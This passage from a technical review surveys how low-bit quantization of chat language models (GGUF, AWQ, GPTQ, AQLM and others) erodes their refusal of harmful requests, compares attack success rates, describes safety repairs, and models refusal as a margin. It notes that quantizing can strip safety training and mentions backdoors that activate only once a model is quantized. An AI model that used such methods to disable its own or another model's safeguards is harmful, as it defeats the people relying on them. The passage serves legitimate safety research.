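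Other research makes this second explanation quite likely for simple 2-bit methods. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that rounding even one early layer to 2 bits caused catastrophic drops in performance, especially in Llama and Mistral models. Models with all layers at 2 bits failed even on easy examples, while 4-bit models became unstable only on difficult ones. A Llama model in that state should struggle to give usable instructions. Some of the 38.6% that Chen and colleagues report for 2-bit AWQ may therefore be replies that neither refused nor gave real help. A usefulness score beside each attack success rate would help separate these replies from the ones that did help.

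Some methods work better than others at 2 bits, but even the better ones can lose many refusals. AQLM did well at that width in the comparison by Kharinaev and colleagues. It encodes short groups of weights together, using entries from a learned list, instead of rounding each weight separately. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, 2-bit AQLM had an attack success rate of 40.1%, about the same as AWQ's and more than double AQLM's rate at 4 bits.

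### A 3-bit model that stopped declining

The clearest early report of a drop at 3 bits comes from Hong and colleagues, who compressed the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with GPTQ and AWQ. At 4 bits, both builds scored no more than 5 points worse than the original on any of the eight aspects of trustworthiness. At 3 bits, the GPTQ build's toxicity score got worse by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

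In the toxicity test, the model receives prompts that may lead to offensive text, along with a standing instruction not to write any. The original model and the 8-bit and 4-bit builds responded to 10% to 60% of these prompts, depending on the build and the test. The 3-bit GPTQ build responded to about 80%. Its replies also became far more toxic, so the increase can't just come from a change in how it words refusals.

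The 3-bit AWQ build degraded much less, staying within 5 points of the original on toxicity and most other aspects. Its largest loss was about 10 points, on fairness, and it also did noticeably worse when the prompt contained misleading examples.

To check whether the GPTQ build could still follow instructions, Hong and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

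| Method | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTQ | 7.00 | 6.85 | 6.55 | 2.89 |
| AWQ | 7.00 | 6.99 | 6.73 | 6.42 |

GPTQ's score drops by 0.45 points from 16 bits to 4 bits, then by 3.66 points from 4 bits to 3 bits. AWQ's score shows no such drop. So for this model, toxic replies and poor instruction-following both appear in the 3-bit GPTQ build but not in the AWQ build of the same nominal width.

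On MMLU, however, the GPTQ build lost only about 8 points. Hong and colleagues warn that an attacker could therefore remove a model's safety training by quantizing it, with a moderate loss of ability. The MT-Bench score makes this less worrying, because a model that answers exam questions fairly well but scores 2.89 out of 10 in conversation would be of little use as an assistant, for harmful purposes or any others. It can still write toxic text, which takes much less skill than explaining how to carry out a dangerous task.

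The choice of sample text also matters more at 3 bits than at 4. Across three versions of the 3-bit GPTQ build, scores on some aspects varied by as much as 15 points. That variation is too small to explain a 50-point drop, but on a measure with a smaller loss, it can make a 3-bit build look either acceptable or poor.

### Recent large models at 2 bits

People may need very low bit widths to fit large models in memory. A 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and a little over 20 GB at 2.5. But refusal tests of recent large models at 2 bits are hard to find. The largest model in the low-bit studies above is the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

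Work on other abilities has the same gap. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 2-bit builds of two sizes of Qwen3, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The builds were less accurate, and they often failed to find a line of reasoning that led to the answer or to commit to one. The study left out models with 70 billion or more weights because running them was too expensive. It also cites a shortage of public 2-bit builds that fit its set-up as an obstacle to testing other recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4.

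If a reasoning model uses its written reasoning to decide whether a request is harmful, damage to that reasoning could change how often it refuses. The Qwen3 tests at 2 bits covered reasoning benchmarks but not refusal, so they don't show whether such a model would refuse more or less often.

Better quantization methods might also move the drop to a lower bit width. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* used a GPTQ-style method and mentions that QuIP#, a more advanced method, might reconstruct 2-bit weights better. If refusal fails because the rounding error is too large, a method with less error at 2 bits should preserve more refusals. Chen and colleagues' tests of AQLM are a reason not to assume this, though AQLM's extra training makes the results hard to interpret.

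### The range of the drop, and whether usefulness goes with it

The table shows where each model or method had its largest loss below 4 bits. Text quality is the BERTScore reported by Kadadekar, which rates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Changes in text quality and MMLU score are relative to the original model, or to Q8_0 for the two 7-billion-weight GGUF models.

| Model | Method | Measure | Step with the largest loss | Loss (points) | Usefulness |
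| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF | keyword | Q3_K_S to Q2_K | 43 | text quality down more than 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF | judge | Q4_K_M to Q3_K_S | 3 | text quality up 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GGUF | keyword | Q3_K_S to Q2_K | 50 | MMLU down 35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GGUF | judge | Q3_K_S to Q2_K | 11 | MMLU down 35 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF | judge | Q3_K_S to Q2_K | 7 | text quality down 2 |
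| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF | keyword | Q4_K_M to Q3_K_S | 10 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF | judge | Q3_K_S to Q2_K | 4 | text quality up 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AWQ, QLoRA | attack success | 4 to 3 bits | 12, 25 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AQLM, LLM-QAT | attack success | 3 to 2 bits | 11.5 each | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | GPTQ | toxicity score | 4 to 3 bits | about 50 | MT-Bench 6.55 to 2.89 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | AWQ | toxicity score | no large loss at 3 bits | 5 or less | MT-Bench 6.73 to 6.42 |

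The drop seems to start a full bit lower in the GGUF models than in the Llama 2 models, but much of that difference comes from how the formats are labeled. A Q2_K file uses about 3.2 bits per weight, which makes it roughly the same size as a plain 3-bit build with groups of 128 weights, so the drop at Q2_K and the drop at 3 bits may well be the same drop. If so, it usually begins between about 3.6 bits per weight, the average for Q3_K_S, and 3.2. This estimate is rough because the averages vary by model and the Llama 2 tests may have used a different group size. With two of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, refusal also fell further between 3 bits and 2.

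Refusal loss doesn't depend on model size in a simple way. Within the GGUF series, only the two models with under 2 billion weights collapse when refusals are counted by keyword, and the judged loss is larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B than for Qwen2.5-7B. But the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 lost far more under 3-bit GPTQ than any of the smaller models did at Q3_K_S. Having 13 billion weights therefore doesn't protect a model from a bad 3-bit build. These results don't show that larger models are more fragile, because the Llama 2 build may have used fewer bits than a Q3_K_S file and the quantization methods differ.

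In the worst cases, models lose their usefulness at the same bit width at which refusal fails. Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K and the 3-bit GPTQ build of Llama 2 both lost much of their general ability. Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K probably did too. Its keyword refusal rate fell by 57 points, but it isn't on Kadadekar's list of builds whose refusal fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed within 5 points of the baseline, so its text quality must have dropped by more than 5 points.

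Some low-bit GGUF builds on the list appear to have lost refusals and nothing else. By keyword, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points of refusal while its text quality rose by 1 point, and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K lost 12.3 points while its text quality rose by 2.4. Both losses are less than 4 points when scored by the judge, so refusals worded in new ways may explain most of the keyword losses. Mistral-7B at Q2_K is a better example because it lost 11.4 points by keyword and 8.4 by the judge, while its text quality fell by only 2.1.

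Compressing the KV cache gives a clearer case of refusal failing on its own. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when its perplexity had risen by only 3%. Rounding the cache damages a model differently from rounding its weights, so this shows only that a model can lose refusals with little rise in perplexity.

Refusal can drop suddenly even when damage inside the model builds up gradually. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) compared two models before and after rounding, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The features got worse gradually as bits were removed. In Gemma-2-2B, 48.7% of them were noticeably less faithful at 6 bits, though none had been destroyed. In Kadadekar's tests of other models, the judge's scores showed almost no change in refusal at Q6_K.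 A model can apparently have considerable internal damage before it refuses less often.

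## Why builds with the same bit width refuse differently

Two builds of one model with about the same number of bits per weight can differ by 60 percentage points in how often they refuse. The gap is widest in Llama-3.2-1B. When Kadadekar counted refusals by keyword, the Q4_K_M build refused 90.5% of harmful requests, the AWQ build 31.8% and the GPTQ build 25.5%.

### AWQ and GPTQ at about 4 bits

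Kadadekar tested five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds on the same 220 prompts as the GGUF builds, and compared each with its 16-bit original, or with the Q8_0 build for the two largest models. All eleven refused less often than these baselines, by 12 to 68 percentage points, as measured by keyword matching. The table gives the changes in refusal rate and text quality (BERTScore) in percentage points.

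| Model | Refusal, Q4_K_M | Refusal, AWQ | Refusal, GPTQ | Text quality, AWQ | Text quality, GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3 | −62 | −68 | +8.3 | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4 | −25 | −48 | down more than 5 | down more than 5 |
| Phi-2 | −4 | – | −55 | – | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10 | −23 | −21 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −1 | −16 | −12 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1 | −14 | −19 | down more than 5 | down more than 5 |

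(The entries for the Qwen models are an inference. Their AWQ and GPTQ builds aren't on Kadadekar's list of builds that lost refusals while text quality stayed within 5 points.)

The number of bits can't explain these losses. Q3_K_S uses about 3.6 bits per weight, fewer than AWQ or GPTQ, yet the Q3_K_S build refused more often than either on all six models. Banterhearts advises never using AWQ or GPTQ where safety is critical.

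Banterhearts suggests that AWQ and GPTQ preserve the weights that matter most for ordinary text more accurately than the ones responsible for refusal, whereas GGUF rounding treats all the weights in a block alike. This is plausible, but plain round-to-nearest also treats weights alike, and it changed refusal in two of Kaya's three models.

The judge's labels show smaller losses. It labeled 55.7% of the replies from the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B as refusals, down from 100% for the original, a loss of 44.3 points instead of 68. For the AWQ build, the judged rate is about 62.5%, a loss of 37.5 points. Kadadekar's paper reports larger judged changes, of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Banterhearts repeats those two figures in a summary of the results, but also calls the 44.3-point case the worst outcome of the whole project. These figures can't all be right unless partial refusals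 or missing labels were counted differently.

Even a 44-point loss would be severe, and there is some reason to think it's real. The keyword detector and the judge agreed more on the AWQ and GPTQ builds than on the GGUF builds. On the AdvBench prompts, their agreement scores were 0.58 for AWQ, 0.53 for GPTQ and about 0.17 for GGUF, where 0 is chance level. Banterhearts attributes the higher agreement to clearer compliance, which both methods can detect. But agreement scores also tend to be low when nearly every reply gets the same label, as happened with the GGUF builds, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The change of judge is another reason for caution about the two Llama models.

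### What may have changed along with the rounding

It's less clear that AWQ and GPTQ rounding caused the loss, because those builds probably ran in different software from the 16-bit originals. People normally run AWQ and GPTQ files in Hugging Face's software, while GGUF files run in llama.cpp or programs built on it. The 16-bit originals probably ran in the same software as the GGUF builds, since Banterhearts had already published the 16-bit figures in an earlier version that covered only the GGUF series.

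A chat model learns to refuse in a format that puts special markers around the user's message. If one program inserts those markers and another leaves them out or adds a different default instruction, the model may answer quite differently with the same weights.

The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored suspiciously higher on text quality than the original. It gained 8.5 points of BERTScore and 27.3 points of ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reply's wording matches a reference answer. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the build writing long harmful answers where the original wrote short refusals. But Kadadekar describes the quality tests as separate from the safety tests, in which case refusing fewer harmful requests shouldn't raise the quality score. Rounding rarely makes a model much better at anything. A different prompt format or reply length could raise the scores this much and also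 change how often the model refuses.

A control for this would take little work, because Kadadekar already loaded Hugging Face copies of the 16-bit originals for a follow-up study of the models' internals. If those copies refused about 94% of the same prompts, as the baseline did for Llama-3.2-1B, the software would explain little of the difference in refusals. If they refused 40%, most of the apparent effect of AWQ and GPTQ would be due to the software.

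As a control, Kaya ran the 16-bit originals of two models in both MLX and llama.cpp. Both programs received identical token IDs for each prompt, so the formatting couldn't differ. Compliance differed by 2.5 points in one model and 0.8 in the other, and neither difference was significant. Changing the software therefore needn't affect compliance much by itself, and if compliance does change, prompt formatting is the more likely cause.

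Prasad and Pal's 4-bit results for AWQ and Hong and colleagues' 4-bit results for AWQ and GPTQ are also evidence against a general failure of the two methods.

The closest comparison is Llama-3.2-3B, which Kadadekar and Kaya each quantized with AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar's builds refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original, as measured by keyword. In Kaya's tests on 400 jailbreak prompts, the AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original (interval −3.0 to +4.8) and the GPTQ build 5.2 points less often (−9.2 to −1.2). Both results could be correct, because nearly half of Kadadekar's prompts were plain instructions and all of Kaya's were disguised. Still, if AWQ and GPTQ reliably damaged this model's refusals, compliance should have risen on the jailbreak prompts too.

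A build may also refuse differently because its file is faulty. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken and gave each token of the original model's replies roughly 11,000 times less probability than the original did. Keeping some layers at 6 bits didn't help, so Kaya attributes the failure to the GPTQ procedure on that model and excluded the build. Kadadekar's worst builds wrote good text, so they can't have been broken in this way. But when researchers test only one GPTQ file per model, they can't tell whether the method or the file is at fault.

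### Seven 4-bit builds compared

Kaya's comparison avoids most of these problems because it uses the same prompts and judge for every build, and the same program for all but the Q4_K_M build. It tests Qwen2.5-3B on requests with the opening of a compliant reply supplied, and Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts. The table gives shifts in percentage points, and a positive shift means more harmful replies.

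The likelihood loss measures, in nats per token (a logarithmic unit), how much worse a build predicts the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. A loss of 0.144 means the build gives each token about 13% less probability on average, and a loss of 0.265 means about 23% less.

| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss, Qwen | Shift, Qwen | Likelihood loss, Llama | Shift, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
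| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 | 0.026 | – |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 | 0.028 | – |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | broken | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

All three round-to-nearest builds of Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply. These results aren't independent evidence, because the mixed build shares most of its weights with the groups-of-64 build. MXFP4 used the fewest bits and lost the most likelihood, but its tendency to continue a harmful reply didn't change. The differences among these four builds were larger than chance would explain.

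The extra bits didn't help much either. The mixed recipe keeps some attention and feed-forward weights at 6 bits, mainly in the first and last layers, yet its estimated shift was the largest of all. The groups-of-32 build shifted, but Q4_K_M, which takes exactly as many bits, didn't. The gap between those two is only about 5 points, with an uncertainty of 3 or 4 points either way on each, so this pair alone doesn't prove much.

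MXFP4 isn't a safe choice for Qwen2.5-3B in general. On SORRY-Bench, where the model begins its own reply, Kaya's MXFP4 build became 3.2 points more compliant, the same rise as in the ordinary 4-bit build. In Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 caused the largest shift of any build. AWQ, by contrast, shifted Qwen2.5-3B but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged. Testing only one of the two models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

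Among the 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M has the best record so far in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, and it's unclear why. Storing some weights at higher precision can't be the whole reason, because Kaya's mixed recipe does that too and did worse. Kaya found nothing that predicts which builds will refuse differently, and recommends testing each one against its original.

The builds might refuse differently because their rounding errors have different patterns. Kaya measured the patterns' similarity by their cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. GPTQ's error had a cosine of about 0.3 with the round-to-nearest error, while MXFP4's was 0.11 in the Qwen model and 0.07 in the Llama model. The GPTQ and MXFP4 errors were also roughly 20% to 25% larger than the round-to-nearest error. This is expected for GPTQ, because it doesn't always round a weight to the nearest value.

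These builds disturb the same model in different ways, which fits Kaya's evidence from artificial errors that the particular error pattern decides the direction of a shift. But the overall similarity between two error patterns doesn't predict whether they will have the same effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4's error is almost unrelated to the round-to-nearest error, yet it shifts the model further in the same direction, so whatever matters for refusal must be a small part of the whole pattern.

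### Choosing or correcting the errors

If the pattern of quantization errors determines whether a model refuses, someone can choose that pattern. Kaya cites attacks in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. Several groups have instead made low-bit models refuse more.

Chen and colleagues call their repair Q-resafe. It starts from a finished low-bit build and works as follows.

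1. Send the same prompts to the original model and to the build. Treat the original's reply as the preferred one and the build's reply as the rejected one. This needs no human labels.
2. Select the top 60% of weights as safety-critical, using the same gradient-based score as in the AWQ version of the repair, and select again every 1,000 training steps because the scores change.
3. Train the selected weights on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of preference training, and leave the other weights alone.
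4. Round the changes to the build's own low-bit format and add them to its weights.

The training in step 3 minimizes this loss:

- loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, and P₀ is the probability the unrepaired build assigned to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The loss falls when the original model's reply becomes more likely than it was before the repair and the build's own reply becomes less likely.

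The repair worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though it did not fully restore refusal. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3%. With the repair, the rate was 1.6% at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4, 5.9% at 3 and 12.4% at 2, so refusal still weakened below 4 bits. The unrepaired 2-bit builds ranged from 37% to 82%, and even the unrepaired 8-bit builds did worse than the repaired 3-bit build.

Unlike the AWQ version of the repair, this one doesn't keep the critical weights at 16 bits. The repaired 4-bit file takes 3.5 GB, or about 4.4 bits per weight, compared with 12.6 GB for the original.

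Chen and colleagues also varied the share of weights that they trained.

| Share of weights trained | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The last row is the build with no repair, so it doesn't prove the Q-resafe paper's claim that finding the safety-critical weights is essential. Training every weight gave the best result, and ordinary DPO without selection matched Q-resafe, with 1.5% against 1.6% on one type of build and 2.4% for both on another. Selecting weights saves computing time. To show that the selected weights are special, one would have to train a random 60% and get a worse result.

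Quantization involved further training for most of these builds, so the results for three formats without it are more relevant. Repair lowered attack success from 19.2% to 5.2% with LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The 19.2% rate before repair at 8 bits is hard to reconcile with the small shifts that other researchers found at that width, so comparing these results with theirs is unwise.

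### Protecting refusal while rounding

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change how a model is rounded while keeping its full-precision output the same. Their builds store both weights and activations in 4 bits, which loses much more precision than rounding only the weights. Before rounding, they multiply each weight matrix by another matrix and multiply its inputs by the inverse. The two cancel out at full precision but not quite after rounding, so the choice of matrix determines which errors the build has.

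Other quantizers choose such matrices to keep the output close to the original model's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, which is to push the build away from the base model, the version from before chat and safety training. They do this on the 500 possible next tokens where the base and chat models differ most. They use 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. On a 7-billion-weight model, the process takes about 26 minutes, 4 more than the method they built on.

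Their main measure is SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can recognise what is safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit chat model | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 36.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| 4-bit, best earlier method (OSTQuant) | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| 4-bit, Wee and colleagues | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

The GPTQ row is weak evidence about safety, because those builds could hardly predict text. The fair comparison is with OSTQuant, and the gains over it are 2.6, 0.8 and 0.3 points. The test has 11,435 questions, so chance could easily explain the smallest gain but not the largest. The largest may still be overstated, because Wee and colleagues tried a range of settings on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored between 57.0% and 60.1%, and reported the highest score.

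A model can pick the safe answer in a multiple-choice test and still comply with a harmful request. The only direct sign that Wee and colleagues' method protects refusal is their AdvBench test of Qwen2-7B, where attacks succeeded less often against their build than against the other 4-bit builds. They show this result only in a plot.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples, after which the model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of AdvBench prompts. They then quantized it using a method meant to restore the refusal lost in fine-tuning.

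To do this, they trained a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model to tell the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. While quantizing the fine-tuned model, they adjusted the scales and the limits of the rounding range. The adjustment kept activations for harmless prompts close to their previous values and pushed those for harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would have refused. The process used 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

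| Version of the fine-tuned model | Harmful replies | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before quantization | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

Tan and colleagues call the low harmful score in the last row meaningless because the model's replies had become incoherent, and its MMLU score of 28.4% is close to guessing. The build with 4-bit weights is much more interesting because it refused far more often than the 16-bit model it came from and lost only about 3 points on MMLU.

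### Did refusal survive, or did training put it back?

These repairs show that 4-bit weights can support refusal, but not that the original model's refusal survived rounding. Q-resafe trains the weights after rounding, and Q-realign uses harmful prompts to restore refusal that fine-tuning had already damaged. Wee and colleagues' method comes closest to preserving the original model's refusal because it changes only the rounding errors, but it has the least evidence on actual refusals.

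Q-resafe's training data suggests that the quantized model kept some of its ability to refuse. Chen and colleagues got the 1.8% rate at 4 bits after training on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. The original model would have refused few of those prompts, so the training pairs can't have contained many refusals to copy. It seems more likely that the build still had most of what it needed to refuse, and that moving its replies back towards the original's was enough to make it refuse again.

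However, the repaired 4-bit build scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, while the original scored 6.65. Restoring the original's behavior shouldn't by itself produce a higher score than the original's, so the training must have added something too.

Giving the same Q-resafe training to a base model that never had safety training, rounded to the same 4 bits, would help show where the repaired chat model's refusals come from. If the base model then refused as often as the chat model, the training would be the source. If it still complied with most harmful requests, the chat model's refusals must have come from something that rounding left intact. The test should include harmless requests that sound harmful, because MT-Bench and MMLU wouldn't show whether a repaired build had started to refuse too much.

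## How rounding error changes a decision to refuse

Rounding error grows by a roughly constant factor with each bit removed, yet the refusal rate sometimes stays steady down to one bit width and drops sharply at the next. This can happen because a model either refuses a request or doesn't, so a small error can weaken its tendency to refuse without changing the reply, while a somewhat larger error makes it comply.

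### Refusal as a decision with a margin

After a harmful request, a chat model gives every possible first token a score. The *margin* m is the score of the highest-scoring refusing opening, such as "I cannot", minus that of the highest-scoring complying one, such as "Sure". Rounding the weights changes both scores, so it can raise or lower the margin. If the margin falls below zero, the model switches from refusing to complying.

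The scores depend on billions of weights, so the change in the margin is a sum of very many small contributions, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero and has standard deviation σ, then:

- share of refusals that flip = Φ(−m / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula gives the share of prompts with margin m that a typical build would flip. It doesn't describe random variation on a single prompt, because a build's rounding errors never change.

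Suppose, as an invented example, that σ is 1 at 4 bits and is proportional to the rounding step. It is then about 2.14 at 3 bits and 5 at 2 bits.

| Bit width | σ | Flips at margin 4 | Flips at margin 2 | Flips at margin 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.003% | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 2 | 5 | 21% | 34% | 42% |

At a margin of 4, going from 4 bits to 3 slightly more than doubles the disturbance but multiplies the flips by about a thousand. Refusal barely changes until 3 bits, then drops by 18 points in one step. At a margin of 1, refusal starts to fall at 4 bits and drops another 10 to 16 points with each further bit removed. The same rounding can therefore cause a sudden drop on one set of prompts and a steady loss on another.

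Margins vary across a real set of prompts. If they average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the refusal rate falls from 97.7% at full precision to 96.3% at 4 bits, 91.4% at 3 and 77.1% at 2. The drop still steepens, but it starts at a higher bit width because the prompts with small margins flip first.

*QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in quantized models, solves the same formula for the fewest bits that keep flips below a chosen rate. It assumes that σ halves with each added bit, so a decision with half the margin needs exactly one more bit. It concludes that open-ended questions about bias need more bits than refusal because their margins are narrower. The same reasoning should apply to jailbreaks, which presumably work by shrinking the margin. A quantized model could therefore refuse plain harmful requests reliably and still change its answer to many jailbreaks.

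### Why symmetric noise can't flip more than half

Φ(−m / σ) stays below 50% however large σ gets, because a very noisy disturbance makes refusal and compliance about equally likely.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) compared the tokens that two diffusion language models (which fill in several tokens at once) chose before and after their weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits. When the leading tokens were nearly tied, 47% of choices changed in one model and 51% in the other. The models were answering maths questions, not refusing requests, but the results show that quantization can act like noise with no preferred direction.

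Rounding can flip more than half of a model's refusals only if it pushes most margins the same way. If d is the average push, and is negative when it works against refusal, the formula becomes Φ(−(m + d) / σ). With a margin m of 4 and σ of 1, an average push of −4.5 flips 69% of refusals, while noise alone would flip almost none.

Symmetric noise alone probably can't explain the largest losses. Counted by keyword, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B lost 66% and 73% of the original's refusals, more than such noise can cause. By the judge's labels, they lost about 38% and 44%. Noise could flip 44% of refusals only if σ were about seven times the typical margin. A build that noisy should have trouble producing sensible text, but these two scored well on text quality. If the losses are real, something pushed the margins in one direction, possibly the rounding or a difference in prompt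 format between the programs that ran the builds.

The 50% ceiling applies to a single decision, but a model that starts to refuse can switch to complying a few tokens later. If a reply passes through four points where this could happen, each with an independent 21% chance of a permanent switch, 61% of refusals fail. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, so there are probably few such points, but losing slightly more than half of refusals still wouldn't prove that rounding error systematically favors compliance.

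Symmetric noise, which pushes equally towards refusing and complying, can also lower the refusal rate. When the original model nearly always refuses plain harmful requests, almost every changed decision is a lost refusal. Jailbreak prompts are a better test of whether rounding error favors one direction. The original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts. Symmetric noise would tend to move that figure towards 50%, but it fell to 34.8% in the 4-bit version.

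### Tests of the margin model

The most detailed test uses reward models, which score replies and pick the better one, so each choice has a measurable margin. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compared choices before and after 4-bit quantization in 30 combinations of model and method. Between 89% and 100% of the choices that flipped had an original margin of less than 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, usually by 20% to 45%.

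Their results also show how noise can cause a net loss of correct choices. When they rounded a reward model with 0.6 billion weights to 4 bits, 258 correct choices became wrong and 110 wrong ones became correct. A wrong choice was about three times as likely to flip as a correct one (30% against 10%), but the model started with seven times as many correct choices.

Larger reward models flipped fewer of their choices. The share of choices within two σ of a tie fell from 24.9% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in the one with 8 billion. If refusal margins also widen with size, larger chat models should keep more of their refusals at a given bit width. This prediction fits some of the results for small models, but not those for the SmolLM2 family.

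The formula is less accurate for chat models that act as judges. It predicted that plain 4-bit rounding would flip 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts, but the rounding flipped 37.6%, because some verdicts flipped even with margins of three to five σ. A chat model deciding whether to refuse resembles these judges more than it resembles a reward model, so the formula probably predicts too few lost refusals too.

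In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, which Kaya describes, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared the effect of real 4-bit rounding on first-token margins with the effect of random noise in the weights. Random noise produced fewer flips than real rounding did. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, so the margin still seems to matter even though rounding error doesn't behave like random noise.

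One reason may be that rounding shrinks margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. By Kaya's account, they concluded that quantization mainly shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and shrinks them more for some kinds of decision than for others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

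Shrinking a margin makes a decision easier for any remaining noise or push to flip, but can't flip it alone, because half of a positive margin is still positive. In the example above, a margin of 4 that shrank to 2 at 3 bits would flip 18% of the time instead of 3%. Shrinkage could make the drop in refusals steeper, and it would explain why a noise model might predict too few flips.

Research on social bias provides evidence that small margins cause the flips, rather than just correlating with them. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* covers 50 quantized models, whose uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as their confident ones. When the researchers used preference training to change a model's uncertainty, the rate of flips changed too. Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment on refusal, which would be to train a model to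 refuse by a wider margin and check whether its 4-bit version keeps more refusals.

#### Where the model breaks down

Treating refusal as a single decision with a margin doesn't explain the number of labels that changed at 8 bits. If many prompts are near a tie, the number of changed labels should be roughly proportional to σ, so a 4-bit build should change up to 17 times as many as an 8-bit one. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, the 4-bit build changed only about twice as many.

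A larger rounding error probably changes few additional labels because a written reply involves hundreds of token choices, and even a small error can change an early one. Only 8% of replies from the 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B matched the original model's word for word. Once an early token differs, the label becomes something like a fresh random draw, and a larger error can do little more than repeat the draw. This would also explain why the 4-bit build changed about as many labels as random sampling does.

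Models that return only a choice fit the margin model's prediction more closely. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two decision models and found that Q8_0 changed about 1% of decisions and the 4-bit builds changed at least 5%, while repeat runs in the same program changed none. So the margin model may describe the opening of a reply reasonably well but the rest of it poorly.

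At 2 bits, the margin by which a model refuses a request may no longer be meaningful. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* attributes failures at 4 bits to a signal that weakens but remains, and failures at 2 bits to a breakdown of the computation that produces the signal. If that computation has broken down, a 2-bit build should fail on blatant requests about as often as on borderline ones. If the margins are intact and only the noise has grown, it should lose the refusals with small margins first and keep many of those with large margins. Recording the original model's margin for each prompt would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

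### Kaya's matched errors

The margin model does not show whether the push d comes from the particular rounding error or from the language model's response to any disturbance. Kaya distinguishes these two causes using artificial errors that match the real 4-bit error in size.

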